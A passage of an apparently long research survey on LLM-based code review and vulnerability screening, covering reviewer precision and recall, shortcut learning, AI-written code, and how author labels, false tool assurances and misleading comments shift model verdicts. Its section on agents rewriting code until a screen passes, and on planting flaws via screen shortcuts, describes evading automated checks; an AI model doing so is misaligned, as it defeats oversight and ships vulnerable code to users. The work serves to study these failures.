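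Most earlier reviewing models received only the diff, perhaps with a few surrounding lines. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 access to the repository and let it run code, it found more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. With this access, a reviewer can look up callers that the diff leaves out and run the code to test for suspected problems. Training GPT-5 specifically for code review improved it further.

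OpenAI deliberately accepted somewhat lower recall in return for higher precision, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm,

where each C is a cost. If p is the probability that the comment is correct, the value is positive when

p > (C_verification + C_false alarm) / (C_saved + C_false alarm).

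Suppose that checking a comment takes half an hour and a false alarm wastes another hour. If missing a bug would lose ten hours, the reviewer should comment when the bug is at least 14% likely to be real, but if missing it would lose only one hour, the threshold rises to 75%. The formula therefore allows comments on severe flaws even at low confidence, provided that the reviewer estimates their harm correctly. That estimate is hard for serious vulnerabilities because the harm may not appear for years, if ever.

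OpenAI uses different, more sensitive checks while training code-writing models. These checks can have extra information about the task, and their false alarms do not interrupt a developer. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using the same checker in training and in deployment, partly because a model trained too hard to satisfy a checker may write overly cautious or stylised code.

When the deployed reviewer comments on a change at OpenAI, the author changes the code in response 52.7% of the time. This rate resembles precision, though an author may ignore a correct comment or make a harmless change to satisfy a wrong one. The rate doesn't measure missed flaws, because it counts only cases where the reviewer commented. Suppose two reviewers screen code that includes 100 flawed changes, and authors act on every correct comment and no others. One reviewer posts 20 correct comments and 18 false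 alarms, and the other posts 80 and 72. Both have a rate of 53%, but the first misses 80 flaws and the second misses 20.

OpenAI measured recall separately, on issues in its own codebase that people had already confirmed. The reviewer found a substantial share of them even with little computation, but it consistently found fewer in code written by Codex than in code written by people. The confirmed issues came from comments by an earlier reviewing model, so the test left out any flaw that model had missed. The results therefore probably overstate recall, especially if successive models tend to miss the same flaws.

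Developers also acted less often on comments about Codex's code. The reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. The reviewer may raise more false alarms on AI-written code, or people may be less careful with code they did not write. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code, but that is generous given the lower recall, which they suggest may reflect a distribution shift.

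In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) said that the reviewer's training should not depend on whether a person or an agent wrote the code. This would keep authorship from becoming a cue, but it does not guarantee equal performance on the two kinds of code. The reviewer and the code generator also share the same underlying model. If that model does not recognise a type of flaw, it may both write the flaw and approve it.

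### Developers' reactions as a training signal

After deployment, a company can use developers' responses to review comments to improve its reviewer. Trębacz describes these responses as extra training signal but warns that they could favour what is easy to measure. Developers can also mistake correct comments for wrong ones. Trębacz recalls repeatedly dismissing Codex's comments as wrong, then finding after an hour's work that they were right. If developers ignore such comments and the company trains on their reactions, the reviewer learns to stop making them.

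Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses developers' reactions to tune its code reviewer, Bugbot. In *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, Zhao reports that developers had resolved 78% of the bugs Bugbot reported by the time they merged the change, up from 52% in July 2025. A language model judged whether each bug had been resolved. Cursor treats unresolved reports as false positives. Bugbot also turns downvotes, replies and human reviewers' comments into rules for future reviews. Only the reviewers' comments point to flaws that Bugbot missed, and only when a reviewer noticed them.

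Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a similar product. Several agents examine a change and the surrounding code, each looking for a different kind of problem, and a further step checks their findings against what the code does. A review takes about 20 minutes, costs $15 to $25 on average and does not block a merge by default. Anthropic tunes the reviewer using counts of positive and negative reactions. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that Anthropic's own engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect.

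That figure cannot be compared with Bugbot's. If developers fix 50 of 100 reported problems, mark one as wrong and ignore the other 49, the reviewer has an error rate of 50% by Cursor's measure and 1% by Anthropic's. Comments that are quick to understand and easy to fix also score better on both measures. A comment about a missing null check therefore scores better than one about a flaw that spans five files, although the larger flaw may be far more dangerous. An agent that tries to resolve every comment will also raise the resolution rate, whether or not the comments are right.

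To learn about missed flaws, a company has to start from known failures instead of comments. Anthropic did this with the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of them before release. These bugs had all got past the existing checks, so they were probably harder to catch than average. The analysis gives no false positive rate, and it covers only bugs that caused an incident, which leaves out any vulnerability that nobody has yet exploited or discovered.

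## Does the failure carry over to AI-written code?

A screen will repeat the older detectors' failure on AI-written code if four premises are true:

1. The screen's developers collected its flawed and safe examples in different ways, so features unrelated to the flaws separate the two groups.
2. The screen uses those features to reach its verdicts.
3. The link between those features and flaws is different in AI-written code.
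4. Ordinary use does not reveal the resulting errors.

If the first three premises hold, the screen would be less accurate on AI-written code than its test scores suggest. If the fourth also holds, the problem could persist. The argument is strongest for classifiers trained with unrelated functions as safe examples. It doesn't apply to rule-based analysers, which have no training examples. For the other screens, there is little or no evidence on at least one premise.

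| Screen | 1. Different collection | 2. Screen uses it | 3. Different link in AI-written code | 4. Errors stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based analyser | fails | fails | does not apply | holds for misses |
| Classifier trained with unrelated safe functions | holds | holds for several tested models | likely, with one small direct test | holds for misses |
| Classifier or probe trained on flawed and repaired pairs | weaker, but repairs look alike | plausible | untested | holds for misses |
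| Prompted model | fails as stated | little evidence in the best models | untested | holds for misses |
| Trained reviewing agent | holds for inserted bugs | partly | lower recall at one company, cause unknown | fails where the company measures recall |

### How a length rule would fail

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 70% of the vulnerable functions in a training set are long, but only 20% of the safe ones are. A classifier that learns to flag long functions will do fairly well on similar code. The table shows how this rule performs on 1,000 functions, 50 of them vulnerable, in three situations.

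| Code | Vulnerable functions flagged | Safe functions flagged | Alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training set | 70% | 20% | 225 | 16% |
| AI-written, 80% long regardless of flaws | 80% | 80% | 800 | 5% |
| AI-written, 10% long regardless of flaws | 10% | 10% | 100 | 5% |

If 80% of AI-written functions are long, the classifier's recall rises from 70% to 80%, even though its alarms are now correct no more often than random ones. A team that measured only recall would think the classifier had improved. If only 10% of AI-written functions are long, the rule still does no better than chance, but it raises fewer alarms than before and misses 45 of the 50 flaws.

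### Which screens learn from mismatched examples?

Classifiers trained on datasets such as BigVul meet the first premise, because the flawed examples in these datasets are functions that a fix changed and the safe examples are functions that it didn't change. There is also good evidence that some of these classifiers use features unrelated to the flaw, such as the layout of BigVul's code. Huang and colleagues' comparison of paired and unpaired training data suggests the same for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

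Training on pairs of flawed and repaired functions, as Lbath and Amini did for their probe, removes most differences in project and subject, though the typical look of a repair remains. Pairs seem particularly important for probes. *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (2026) measured what simple classifiers can extract from the activations of code models. The classifiers separated types of flaw with an average AUC of about 0.91, roughly 0.23 higher than when they separated vulnerable code from secure code. The activations therefore indicate the kind of code much more clearly than whether it has a flaw. If most of the database code in a training set were vulnerable, a probe could score well just by recognising database code. Pairs prevent this because both versions of a function do the same job.

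A prompted model has no labelled training set for this task, so the first premise does not hold as stated. Reviewing agents trained on inserted bugs are an intermediate case, because OpenAI's inserted bugs left some traces in the code, but its critic models did not rely only on those traces.

### Length and layout

The third premise depends on how AI-written code differs from human-written code. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared 787,562 human-written functions from public repositories with versions of the same functions written by DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and an OpenAI model (GPT-3.5 for Python and Java, gpt-oss-20B for C). Each model received the function's signature and a short description of its purpose. The last column of the table comes from a later test of Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks.

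| Language | Lines per human function | Lines per AI function (average) | Range across the three models | Opus 4.8, relative to human length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 12.8 | 6.6 | 5.7–7.2 | 99% |
| Java | 14.1 | 7.8 | 6.8–9.0 | 95% |
| C | 26.4 | 11.4 | 7.1–14.5 | 79% |

The three older models wrote functions about half as long as the human ones, the opposite of the 80% case in the invented example. A rule that flags long functions would therefore raise too few alarms on their code. It would raise about as many alarms on Opus 4.8's Python and Java as on human code. So the third premise can be true for one model and false for its successor, at least for length.

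Some of the difference in length may come from the experiment itself. The original programmers knew the rest of the project, while the models had only a description and a signature. The older models were also limited to 512 tokens per answer, a limit that did not apply to Opus 4.8. Improta and colleagues chose the 600 tasks from those where at least two of the older models had produced code with several warnings, so the tasks are not typical.

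Length also remains somewhat useful as a prior. In every language, longer code had more defect warnings, whether a human or an AI wrote it. In Java the correlation was 0.55 for human code and 0.54 for DeepSeek-Coder. These warnings mostly concern general code quality, but the correlations suggest that a complete loss of discrimination, as in the invented example, is an extreme case. When Improta and colleagues held length constant, no measure of complexity or predictability correlated above 0.21 with the number of security findings.

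AI-written code also differs from human-written code in layout. In *Whitespaces Don't Lie*, Nirob, Ehsan and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell the two apart using simple measures of layout, naming and structure. It had an F1 of 0.971, and average indentation and the share of blank lines were among the most informative measures. Such differences could affect detectors that depend on layout, as LineVul did on BigVul. If AI-written code resembles automatically formatted code, LineVul's much lower score after reformatting may predict its performance on such code better than its original score does. However, the study did not look at vulnerabilities, and its training and test code came from the same benchmark.

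### Flaw types and risky functions

Improta and colleagues also ran the rule-based analyser Semgrep on all the functions. The table shows its findings for four types of flaw. Within each language, every author has the same number of functions.

| Type of flaw | Language | Findings in human code | Findings per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system command injection (CWE-78) | Python | 2,243 | about 7,300 to 13,419 |
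| Sensitive data written to logs (CWE-532) | Java | 3,736 | 6,915 to 30,031 |
| Buffer overflow (CWE-120) | C | 29,164 | 14,231 to 22,454 |
| Race condition (CWE-362) | C | 3,089 | 3,739 to 6,593 |

AI-written C code has fewer findings than human-written C code, but it is also much shorter. Dividing the totals by the average function lengths gives roughly 8 findings per thousand lines for human code and 11 to 25 for the models' code. AI-written C therefore seems safer when findings are counted per function, but not when they are counted per line.

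Some differences persisted in code from Opus 4.8, even though its functions were nearly as long as the human ones. Semgrep reported at least one security problem in 30% of the Opus functions, compared with 23% of the human versions. In the Opus code it flagged 26 command injections in Python and 18 race conditions in C, compared with 8 and 9 in the human code. Semgrep matches patterns in the text, so none of these findings is a confirmed flaw.

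Rates of confirmed errors also differ between human-written and AI-written code. Mahmud and colleagues ran C++ solutions to programming-contest problems with runtime checks for illegal operations. Integer overflows occurred in 5.1% of programs by three open-weight models and 0.7% of human programs. Heap overflows, which affect memory allocated while a program runs, were ten times as common in the models' code, but human programs more often read past the end of an array.

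A different mix of flaws can make even a detector without shortcuts less accurate. For example, one trained mostly on buffer overflows may miss command injection. The third premise concerns only whether a given feature remains an equally good sign of a flaw.

The best evidence on that point concerns risky C functions such as `strcpy`. *Human vs AI* (Lee, Ju and colleagues, 2026) compares programmers' answers to Stack Overflow questions with three language models' answers to the same questions. The models used risky functions more often than the programmers did, but less dangerously. A classifier that had learned from human code to flag every `strcpy` would probably raise more alarms on the models' code, with a smaller share of them correct. Stack Overflow answers are often quick demonstrations, though, so the difference might be smaller in production code.

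Developers also tend to give AI different tasks from the ones they do themselves. In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied commits from the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories between 2022 and 2025. They found AI-written code mainly in tests, documentation, refactoring and code connecting existing components, while people still wrote most core logic and security-critical configuration. A classifier that had learned which kinds of code tend to contain flaws could therefore be wrong about AI-written code even if AI wrote exactly like people.

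An early objection to the third premise was that models write like people. Chan and colleagues argued in 2023 that code models learn from human code and so increasingly reproduce its patterns, good and bad. If so, a detector trained on human code should also work on model-written code. The argument may have been more accurate for models that only continue existing code. In *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026), a classifier trained to identify the source of code misclassified 48% of samples from the StarCoder family as human, but only 0.6% of samples from two versions of GPT-4o. The StarCoder family includes several models that were not further trained to follow instructions. Even a similar style would not ensure that the detector works, because a shortcut also depends on how often each style accompanies a flaw.

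### Recognising AI-written code is a different task

Detecting whether a human or a model wrote code (its provenance) is a different problem from detecting flaws in it. According to *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026), human and model code differ mainly in size, structure and scaffolding, and less in security content. The paper suggests sending suspected AI-written code to the checks that such code fails most often, starting with a search for passwords and keys left in the code. A provenance label could help choose checks, but it cannot show that a particular function is vulnerable.

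Provenance detectors also have trouble generalising. Orel and colleagues built a benchmark of two million samples, with AI-written code from 77 models. They trained detectors on solutions to algorithmic problems in Python, Java and C++, then tested them on other languages and other kinds of code, such as research software. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the human and AI classes.

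| Test code | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic, familiar languages | 0.63 |
| Algorithmic, new languages | 0.42 |
| Other kinds of code, familiar languages | 0.20 |
| Other kinds of code, new languages | 0.21 |

Every trained detector scored below random guessing (macro-F1 of 0.46) on the full test set. An analysis of the neural detectors suggested that they relied heavily on templates typical of programming contests. Like the vulnerability detectors, they had apparently learned shortcuts that failed when the kind of code changed.

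There is weaker evidence that provenance detectors get worse as new models appear. *AICD Bench* tested classifiers on identifying the model family behind each code sample. Their average macro-F1 was 0.149 for models in the training data and 0.046 for new models from the same families. The first score was already low, which leaves little room for decline, and results varied greatly between classifiers.

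Djire (2026), in *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, argues that detectors become obsolete as models change. Djire tested three dedicated detectors on 18 programming problems, each with a human solution and one from each of seven code generators. Two of the detectors labelled almost everything AI-written, which gave them an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of 0 for the human class. Almost all of their errors were therefore on human code, and a change in code generators cannot explain those errors. Most of the generators were also several years old. The experiment shows that these detectors did not transfer to a new dataset, but it does not show that they decayed over time.

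The detector that Wang and colleagues used in their study of GitHub may also rely on a dataset artefact. They took their human examples from 2008 to 2010 to be sure that none contained AI-written code, but generated the AI examples with recent models. A detector could do well on that dataset by telling old code from new. It might then overestimate how much recent code is AI-written, which would also affect their findings about where such code appears and what flaws it has.

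Even a perfect provenance detector would not establish the third premise. Let v be the share of vulnerable functions that have some feature, s the share of safe functions that have it, and p the share of all functions that are vulnerable. A comparison of human and AI-written code measures how common the feature is overall,

pv + (1 − p)s,

but a rule based on the feature depends on the difference v − s. In the invented example, 22.5% of the functions similar to the training set are long. If 22.5% of AI-written functions were also long, but equally often with and without flaws, length would not help identify the author, yet the length rule would be useless. Conversely, tabs could identify every AI-written function without affecting the length rule at all.

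Results from Ievtushenko and colleagues also show why code's difference from the training data is, on its own, a poor guide to how much accuracy a detector will lose. In their tests of vulnerability detectors, newer code was furthest from the training code in the models' embeddings, but code from new projects caused the largest loss of accuracy. Measuring the loss on AI-written code requires AI-written functions with reliable labels.

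### Direct tests on AI-written code

Direct tests are rare, but *Data and Context Matter* (2025) ran a small one. The paper trained CodeBERT on VulGate, a dataset that builds on earlier vulnerability datasets, then tested it on 150 vulnerable and 150 safe samples generated by Claude. Three security experts spent about 25 hours checking the samples. The table compares the results with those on two human-written test sets.

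| Test set | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux code from 2024 and 2025 | 82.1% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| PrimeVul | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Claude-written samples | 10.3% | 53.1% | 17.3% |

Half the samples were vulnerable and half were safe, so these figures imply that CodeBERT flagged about 10% of Claude's vulnerable samples and 9% of its safe ones. The difference could easily be chance, but with so few samples the true difference could be as large as 8 points. On the Linux code, CodeBERT flagged 82% of the vulnerable functions and about 2% of the others. A second model, UniXcoder, did better than CodeBERT on the test sets.

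The four-premise argument predicts this collapse, but AI authorship may not be the cause. Claude wrote the vulnerable and safe samples for the same purpose, so they would have lacked many of the collection differences found in ordinary datasets. A classifier that relies on those differences would fail on such samples whoever wrote them. Lu and Lagaisse found comparable failures when they moved detectors between datasets of human-written code. Samples written to order may also differ from code that an agent adds to a real project. A fairer test would include functions that people wrote to the same specifications.

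Transfer from AI-written code to human code may also be difficult. *The FormAI Dataset* (2023), which introduced 112,000 AI-generated C programs, suggested that training only on AI-written code would not be enough to find flaws in human code.

LLMVul, the set of AI-assisted C and C++ functions that Farhad and Dass published in September 2026, offers more realistic material. They labelled 1,540 of its 21,430 functions (7.2%) vulnerable but did not test any detectors on the set. They list as an open research question whether detectors trained on human-written code, such as LineVul, generalise to these functions. They also say earlier work has shown that such detectors may not generalise, but they cite the PrimeVul study, which they describe as containing only human-written code.

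Testing LineVul on LLMVul would not settle the question, because the labels come from a vote among three pattern-based tools. A low score could mean that LineVul fails on AI-written code or that its predictions differ from the tools' results. The labels also depend heavily on which functions the code calls. In 411 of the 1,540 vulnerable functions (27%), the assigned weakness is just the use of a dangerous function. If AI-written code uses such functions more safely than human-written code does, as Lee and colleagues found, many of these labels may be wrong.

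Training on LLMVul has the same weakness, since a model can score well by learning the tools' rules. The sample is also narrow, with one repository supplying 29% of the functions and Claude Code credited with 66%. Farhad and Dass extracted functions from the lines each commit added, which favours functions an AI tool wrote from scratch over existing functions it edited.

Comparing AI-written and human-written functions from the same repositories would be more informative. Researchers could label the human-written functions with the same three tools, then test a detector on both groups. If it did much worse on the AI-written functions, neither the project nor the labelling method could easily explain the difference. The result would still measure agreement with the tools, so experts would need to check a sample of flagged and unflagged functions from each group.

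### Why misses stay hidden

A false alarm reaches a person, who can see that the code is fine and complain about it. When a screen misses a flaw, the code is merged, and people may discover the mistake only after an attack, an audit or a crash. The fourth premise is therefore much more plausible for misses than for false alarms.

In the invented example, a team would quickly notice 800 alarms on 1,000 functions. It would be less likely to question 100 alarms instead of the usual 225, and it might conclude that the AI wrote safer code. The limited evidence suggests that too few alarms are the greater concern. The older models in the study by Improta and colleagues wrote shorter functions than people did, and CodeBERT classified about 90% of Claude's vulnerable samples as safe.

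Rule-based analysers, which are not trained on data, can give the same false reassurance. In the contest programs that Mahmud and colleagues examined, a one-standard-deviation increase in length multiplied the odds of a warning from the analyser cppcheck by about six. AI-written programs had lower odds of a warning than human-written programs of the same length. Yet the AI-written programs failed the runtime checks far more often, which a team that judged the code by these warnings would not have noticed.

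Functional tests catch some of these errors and change which code reaches a screen. Among programs that passed every test, the runtime checks found errors in 1.8% of those written by AI and 3.6% of those written by people. This reverses the overall result, but only 19% of the AI programs passed all their tests, compared with 75% of the human ones. A screen that runs after testing may therefore receive AI-written code that is no riskier than human code, at least for short programs like these. The tests did not reveal the remaining flaws, so a team cannot rely on them to expose flaws that the screen misses.

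Missed flaws can also spread. Wang and colleagues found nearly identical insecure templates in unrelated projects, which they attribute to developers using the same models. If those projects also use the same screening classifier, a template it misses could enter all of them. They also found that AI-introduced defects lasted longer and reached more files when human review was shallow.

A company can find what its screen misses by testing it on flaws that people have already confirmed, as OpenAI did. OpenAI's reviewer had lower recall on Codex's code, which is the closest evidence from a screen in use that performance depends on who wrote the code. But a shortcut may not be the cause, since the flaws in Codex's code may be harder to find.

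### Rewriting code until it passes

Coding agents often revise rejected code and resubmit it, as GitHub's agents do when CodeQL reports a problem. If the classifier relies on a shortcut, the agent can get the code accepted either by repairing the flaw or by changing the feature that triggered the alarm. For example, if the classifier flags long functions, the agent could split one in two and leave the overflow in place. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because repeated revision favours any change that gets the code accepted.

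The effect can be large. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a screen passes 30% of flawed functions and 90% of repaired ones. When it rejects a flawed function, the agent writes new versions of that function until one passes. Each new version has a 20% chance of repairing the flaw and otherwise changes only the surface. On each attempt, the chance of a repaired version that passes is 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%, and the chance of a flawed version that passes is 0.8 × 0.3 = 24%. So 0.24 / (0.18 + 0.24) = 57% of the versions that pass are still flawed.

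If the team had discarded every rejected function, 30% of the flawed functions would have passed the screen. With rewriting, the figure rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.57 = 70%, although the screen's error rates are unchanged. A test that submits each function only once would not reveal this increase.

More useful feedback reduces the share of flawed functions that get through. That share falls to about 35% if the screen's explanation of the flaw enables the agent to repair it in 80% of attempts. A bare rejection, or an explanation of the wrong problem, helps the agent much less.

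This calculation is theoretical, not a measurement of real agents. It assumes that attempts are independent and that the screen passes superficially changed code as readily as other flawed code. A screen that responds to the flaw itself would tend to reject every version that still contains it, so repeated attempts would help the agent less. If the screen relies on a shortcut, an agent could do better than the example suggests by learning which changes get its code accepted. Someone who deliberately planted a flaw could exploit the same shortcut by trying different versions until one passed.

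## Authorship labels, comments and other cues around the code

A coding agent usually submits a description with its code change, and a reviewing model may read both. Most older detectors received only the text of a function. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Words Speak Louder Than Code* that review tools such as PR-Agent and CodeRabbit also give the model the change's title and description. Depending on the tool, the prompt may include branch names, commit messages and the results of earlier scans. All of this text can change the model's verdict, even though it has no effect on what the program does.

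### Is a contextual bias a shortcut?

Detectors learned BigVul's layout cue from the dataset's labels, but a prompted model has not been trained on such labels. If it flags fewer functions when the prompt names a senior engineer as the author, this bias presumably comes from its general training, for example from text in which people defer to experts, so cleaning up a vulnerability dataset would not remove it.

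Like function length, the author's name can be changed without removing the flaw, but it could still be a useful prior if experienced programmers write fewer flaws. A model that judges a particular function safe because of the author's name is behaving as if it had a shortcut. Whether it has one in the strict sense is unknown, because these studies do not trace its reliance on the name back to training data.

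An earlier tool result is a harder case because, if the tool is any good, the result is evidence about the code. A reviewer should give it some weight, but a wrong result should not stop the reviewer from finding a flaw visible in the code.

### Authors, consequences and earlier verdicts

Shahriar and colleagues changed only the instruction that came before the code. They used PrimeVul's 435 test pairs and 2,212 vulnerable Java and Python functions. Each type of cue had a reassuring and an alarming version.

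| Cue | Reassuring version | Alarming version |
|---|---|---|
| Author | a principal security engineer who used to work at Google's Project Zero | a newly hired junior developer |
| Framing | recognising safe code avoids delays | missing a flaw can lead to a breach |
| Earlier verdict | an automated analysis marked the code safe | an automated analysis marked the code vulnerable |

The next table shows recall on the C and C++ functions with the alarming version minus recall with the reassuring one, in percentage points. A negative number means the model found more flaws after the reassuring version.

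| Model | Author | Framing | Earlier verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 12.6 | 36.3 | 9.2 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 17.6 | 35.0 | 40.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 16.9 | 19.8 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 21.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 23.5 | 29.7 | −9.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | −4.4 | 21.5 | −9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 | 13.6 | 28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.8 | 19.9 | 4.3 |

All eight models responded to at least some of the cues. Across three language groups and two wordings of each cue, 133 of the 144 differences in recall were statistically significant. The average difference, as a share of each model's recall without any cue, was 33% for framing, 24% for earlier verdicts and 18% for authors.

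A model can respond to an authorship cue even when its results differ little between authors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found almost the same number of flaws whether the prompt named a junior developer or a security engineer as the author. But naming either one raised its recall from 73% to about 83% and its false positive rate from 63% to about 79%. It also flagged 12 vulnerable functions only when the prompt named the junior developer, and 15 others only when the prompt named the security engineer.

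Framing had the largest effect, but it is the least clearly a bias. Under the formula OpenAI uses for its code reviewer, a reviewer should raise its threshold when false alarms do more harm, and the reassuring sentence mentions the delays they cause. This sentence reduced recall by 25 points on average compared with a neutral prompt, while the warning about breaches made almost no difference. A team that mentions delays in its prompt may well want fewer alarms, but it probably does not want recall to fall from 52% to 11%, as it did for LLaMA 3.3.

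### Flagging more code without detecting more flaws

A cue can raise recall by helping a model recognise flaws or by making it more likely to label any code vulnerable. The false positive rate shows which happened. The counts below are for LLaMA 3.3, calculated from its published rates.

| Earlier verdict in the prompt | Vulnerable functions flagged (of 435) | Repaired functions flagged (of 435) | Precision |
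|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 123 | 100 | 55% |
| None | 227 | 215 | 51% |
| Vulnerable | 301 | 294 | 51% |

Showing the model an earlier verdict of "vulnerable" added 74 correct alarms and 79 false ones, compared with showing it no verdict. If the verdict had led the model to examine the code more closely and find 74 more flaws, the number of repairs it wrongly flagged would have stayed near 215 and precision would have risen to 58%.

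The same pattern held for all the models and cues. When Shahriar and colleagues plotted the change in the false positive rate against the change in recall, the slope was 0.99 and the correlation 0.97. They conclude that the cues change how readily a model flags code but not how well it distinguishes vulnerable code from safe code.

The pattern is partly a consequence of the test, however. Without any cue, LLaMA 3.3 flagged 52% of vulnerable functions and 49% of repaired ones. It barely distinguished the two, so anything that made it flag more code was bound to raise both rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 distinguished them better, with a gap of about 10 points between the two rates. With the verdict "vulnerable" as a cue, that gap shrank to about 5.5 points.

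The models' explanations also suggest that the extra alarms were often guesses. GPT-5.2 flagged nine vulnerable functions only when the prompt named the security engineer. Its explanation of the flaw was right for two of them, partly right for two and wrong for five.

The prompts restricted the models to a short structured verdict and at most ten words of explanation, which Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge may have limited their reasoning. An agent that investigates the repository before answering might be less easily swayed. The cues mattered more where the evidence in the code was less obvious. The author cue changed recall by an average of 17 points for flaws that require following a program's state, such as division by zero, and by 9 points for flaws with a recognisable pattern.

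### Assurances and alarms from analysis tools

A bare verdict such as "safe" gives a model nothing specific to verify. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested claims that a model could verify by reading the function. They wrote an analyser that lists a function's risky operations, the checks that protect each one and the checks that are missing. They then gave models either true or false notes about the same operations in PrimeVul functions.

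Each false note was either a false assurance that a vulnerable function contained the check it lacked, or a false alarm that a repaired function still lacked the check the repair had added.

False assurances reduced the share of vulnerable functions that the model deepseek-chat detected from 75% to 64%. False alarms unexpectedly raised the share of repaired functions that it correctly cleared from 67% to 79%, apparently because the alarms led it to look for the check and find it.

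To compare the two kinds of note, Liu and Gao measured how far each moved verdicts towards its own claim:

asymmetry = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)].

The first bracket covers vulnerable functions and the second repaired ones. If false notes only changed how readily a model flags code, both kinds should move verdicts equally and the asymmetry would be zero. Liu and Gao chose this measure after seeing results from four model configurations, then recorded their prediction before testing seven new models. The average asymmetry for the new models was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). False assurances significantly reduced detection in four of the seven, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 configurations.

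The comparison probably overstates how much a false assurance reduces detection. The true notes on a vulnerable function could name the missing check, so replacing them both removed a correct warning and added a false claim. For deepseek-chat, true notes raised detection by about 6 points over no notes, though this was not statistically significant. Losing that warning might therefore explain about half of the 11-point drop.

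The models' answers still suggest that they check alarms more than assurances. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it in a separate request to check each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. So it could usually recognise a false assurance but often did not check unless asked. Some of the difference may still arise because false assurances are harder to refute, since that means establishing that the code lacks a check.

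The effect varied between models and samples. Kimi-k2.6 flagged most functions regardless of the notes. Qwen-plus's responses contradicted false assurances more often than false alarms, and its detection fell by only 1 point in the first sample but by 11 in a later one.

These results qualify Shahriar and colleagues' finding that an unsupported "vulnerable" verdict raised false alarms in most models. Liu and Gao's false warnings named a particular operation, and they prompted the models to reason step by step. Either difference could explain why the models resisted the warnings.

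The greater risk for a screening pipeline is therefore that a tool wrongly reports code as safe. Shahriar and colleagues tested a weaker assurance by telling models that the code had passed pre-merge security checks. This lowered recall in six of the eight models, by 2 to 23 points. Passing such checks may mean little, because rule-based analysers miss many flaws.

### Judges of correctness and quality

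Language models also judge whether code is correct or which of two answers is better. These tasks show how models respond to the appearance of code, although they are not security reviews. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) gave six models programming problems with correct and incorrect solutions, then changed the solutions without affecting what the code does. The table shows GPT-4o's results on Python, converted into the share of solutions it accepted as correct.

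| Change to the code | Correct solutions accepted | Incorrect solutions accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 47.8 points |
| Comment stating that the code is correct | 92.2% | 49.0% | 43.2 points |
| Comment implying an expert author | 84.6% | 39.2% | 45.4 points |
| Comment implying a novice author | 79.6% | 29.0% | 50.6 points |
| Comments describing the wrong task | 60.5% | 17.5% | 43.0 points |
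| Long random variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% | 42.7 points |
| One unused function | 77.7% | 32.8% | 44.9 points |

Most of these changes moved both acceptance rates in the same direction and changed the difference between them much less. Security verdicts showed a similar pattern, although GPT-4o was much better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the security models were at telling flawed code from repaired code.

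Length had a clearer effect when Moon and colleagues lengthened the code further. With eight unused functions added, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 89% of correct solutions, up from 80%, and 53% of incorrect ones, up from 37%. All six models are now old, and newer ones may respond differently.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) asked models to choose the better of two answers to a coding task, and attached a descriptive label to each answer without changing the answer itself. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on code generation. If a label makes the model more likely to choose an answer, accuracy should rise when the answer with that label is correct and fall when it is not.

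| Label on the first answer | Accuracy when that answer is correct | Accuracy when the other is correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 75.4% |
| Extended and highly detailed | 57.6% | 80.2% |
| Written by a well-known model | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Written by the judge's own model family | 67.4% | 73.9% |
| Refined version | 76.7% | 65.5% |

The model chose answers labelled "refined version" more often and those labelled "extended and highly detailed" less often. Labels naming the source had little effect on this task, but on a test-writing task, putting the well-known model's name on the correct answer reduced accuracy from 58% to 43%. The general Qwen judge gave a verdict in the required format only about 44% of the time, so the accuracies for each label may be based on different answers. The GPT-based judge was also affected, with its accuracy on test writing falling from 77% to 63% under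 a label about rich formatting and trivia.

### Misleading comments that made no measurable difference

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) reports the main contrary result. Thornton wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known vulnerability, and tested eight models on them without comments and with comments that wrongly presented the code as safe. Claude Opus 4.6 found 95% of the flaws without comments and 94% with them. The change in detection rate was not statistically significant for any model.

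How much this excludes depends on the verdicts that changed. If the comments caused b missed flaws and also led the model to find c flaws it had missed before, an approximate 95% interval for the loss of recall over n programs is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

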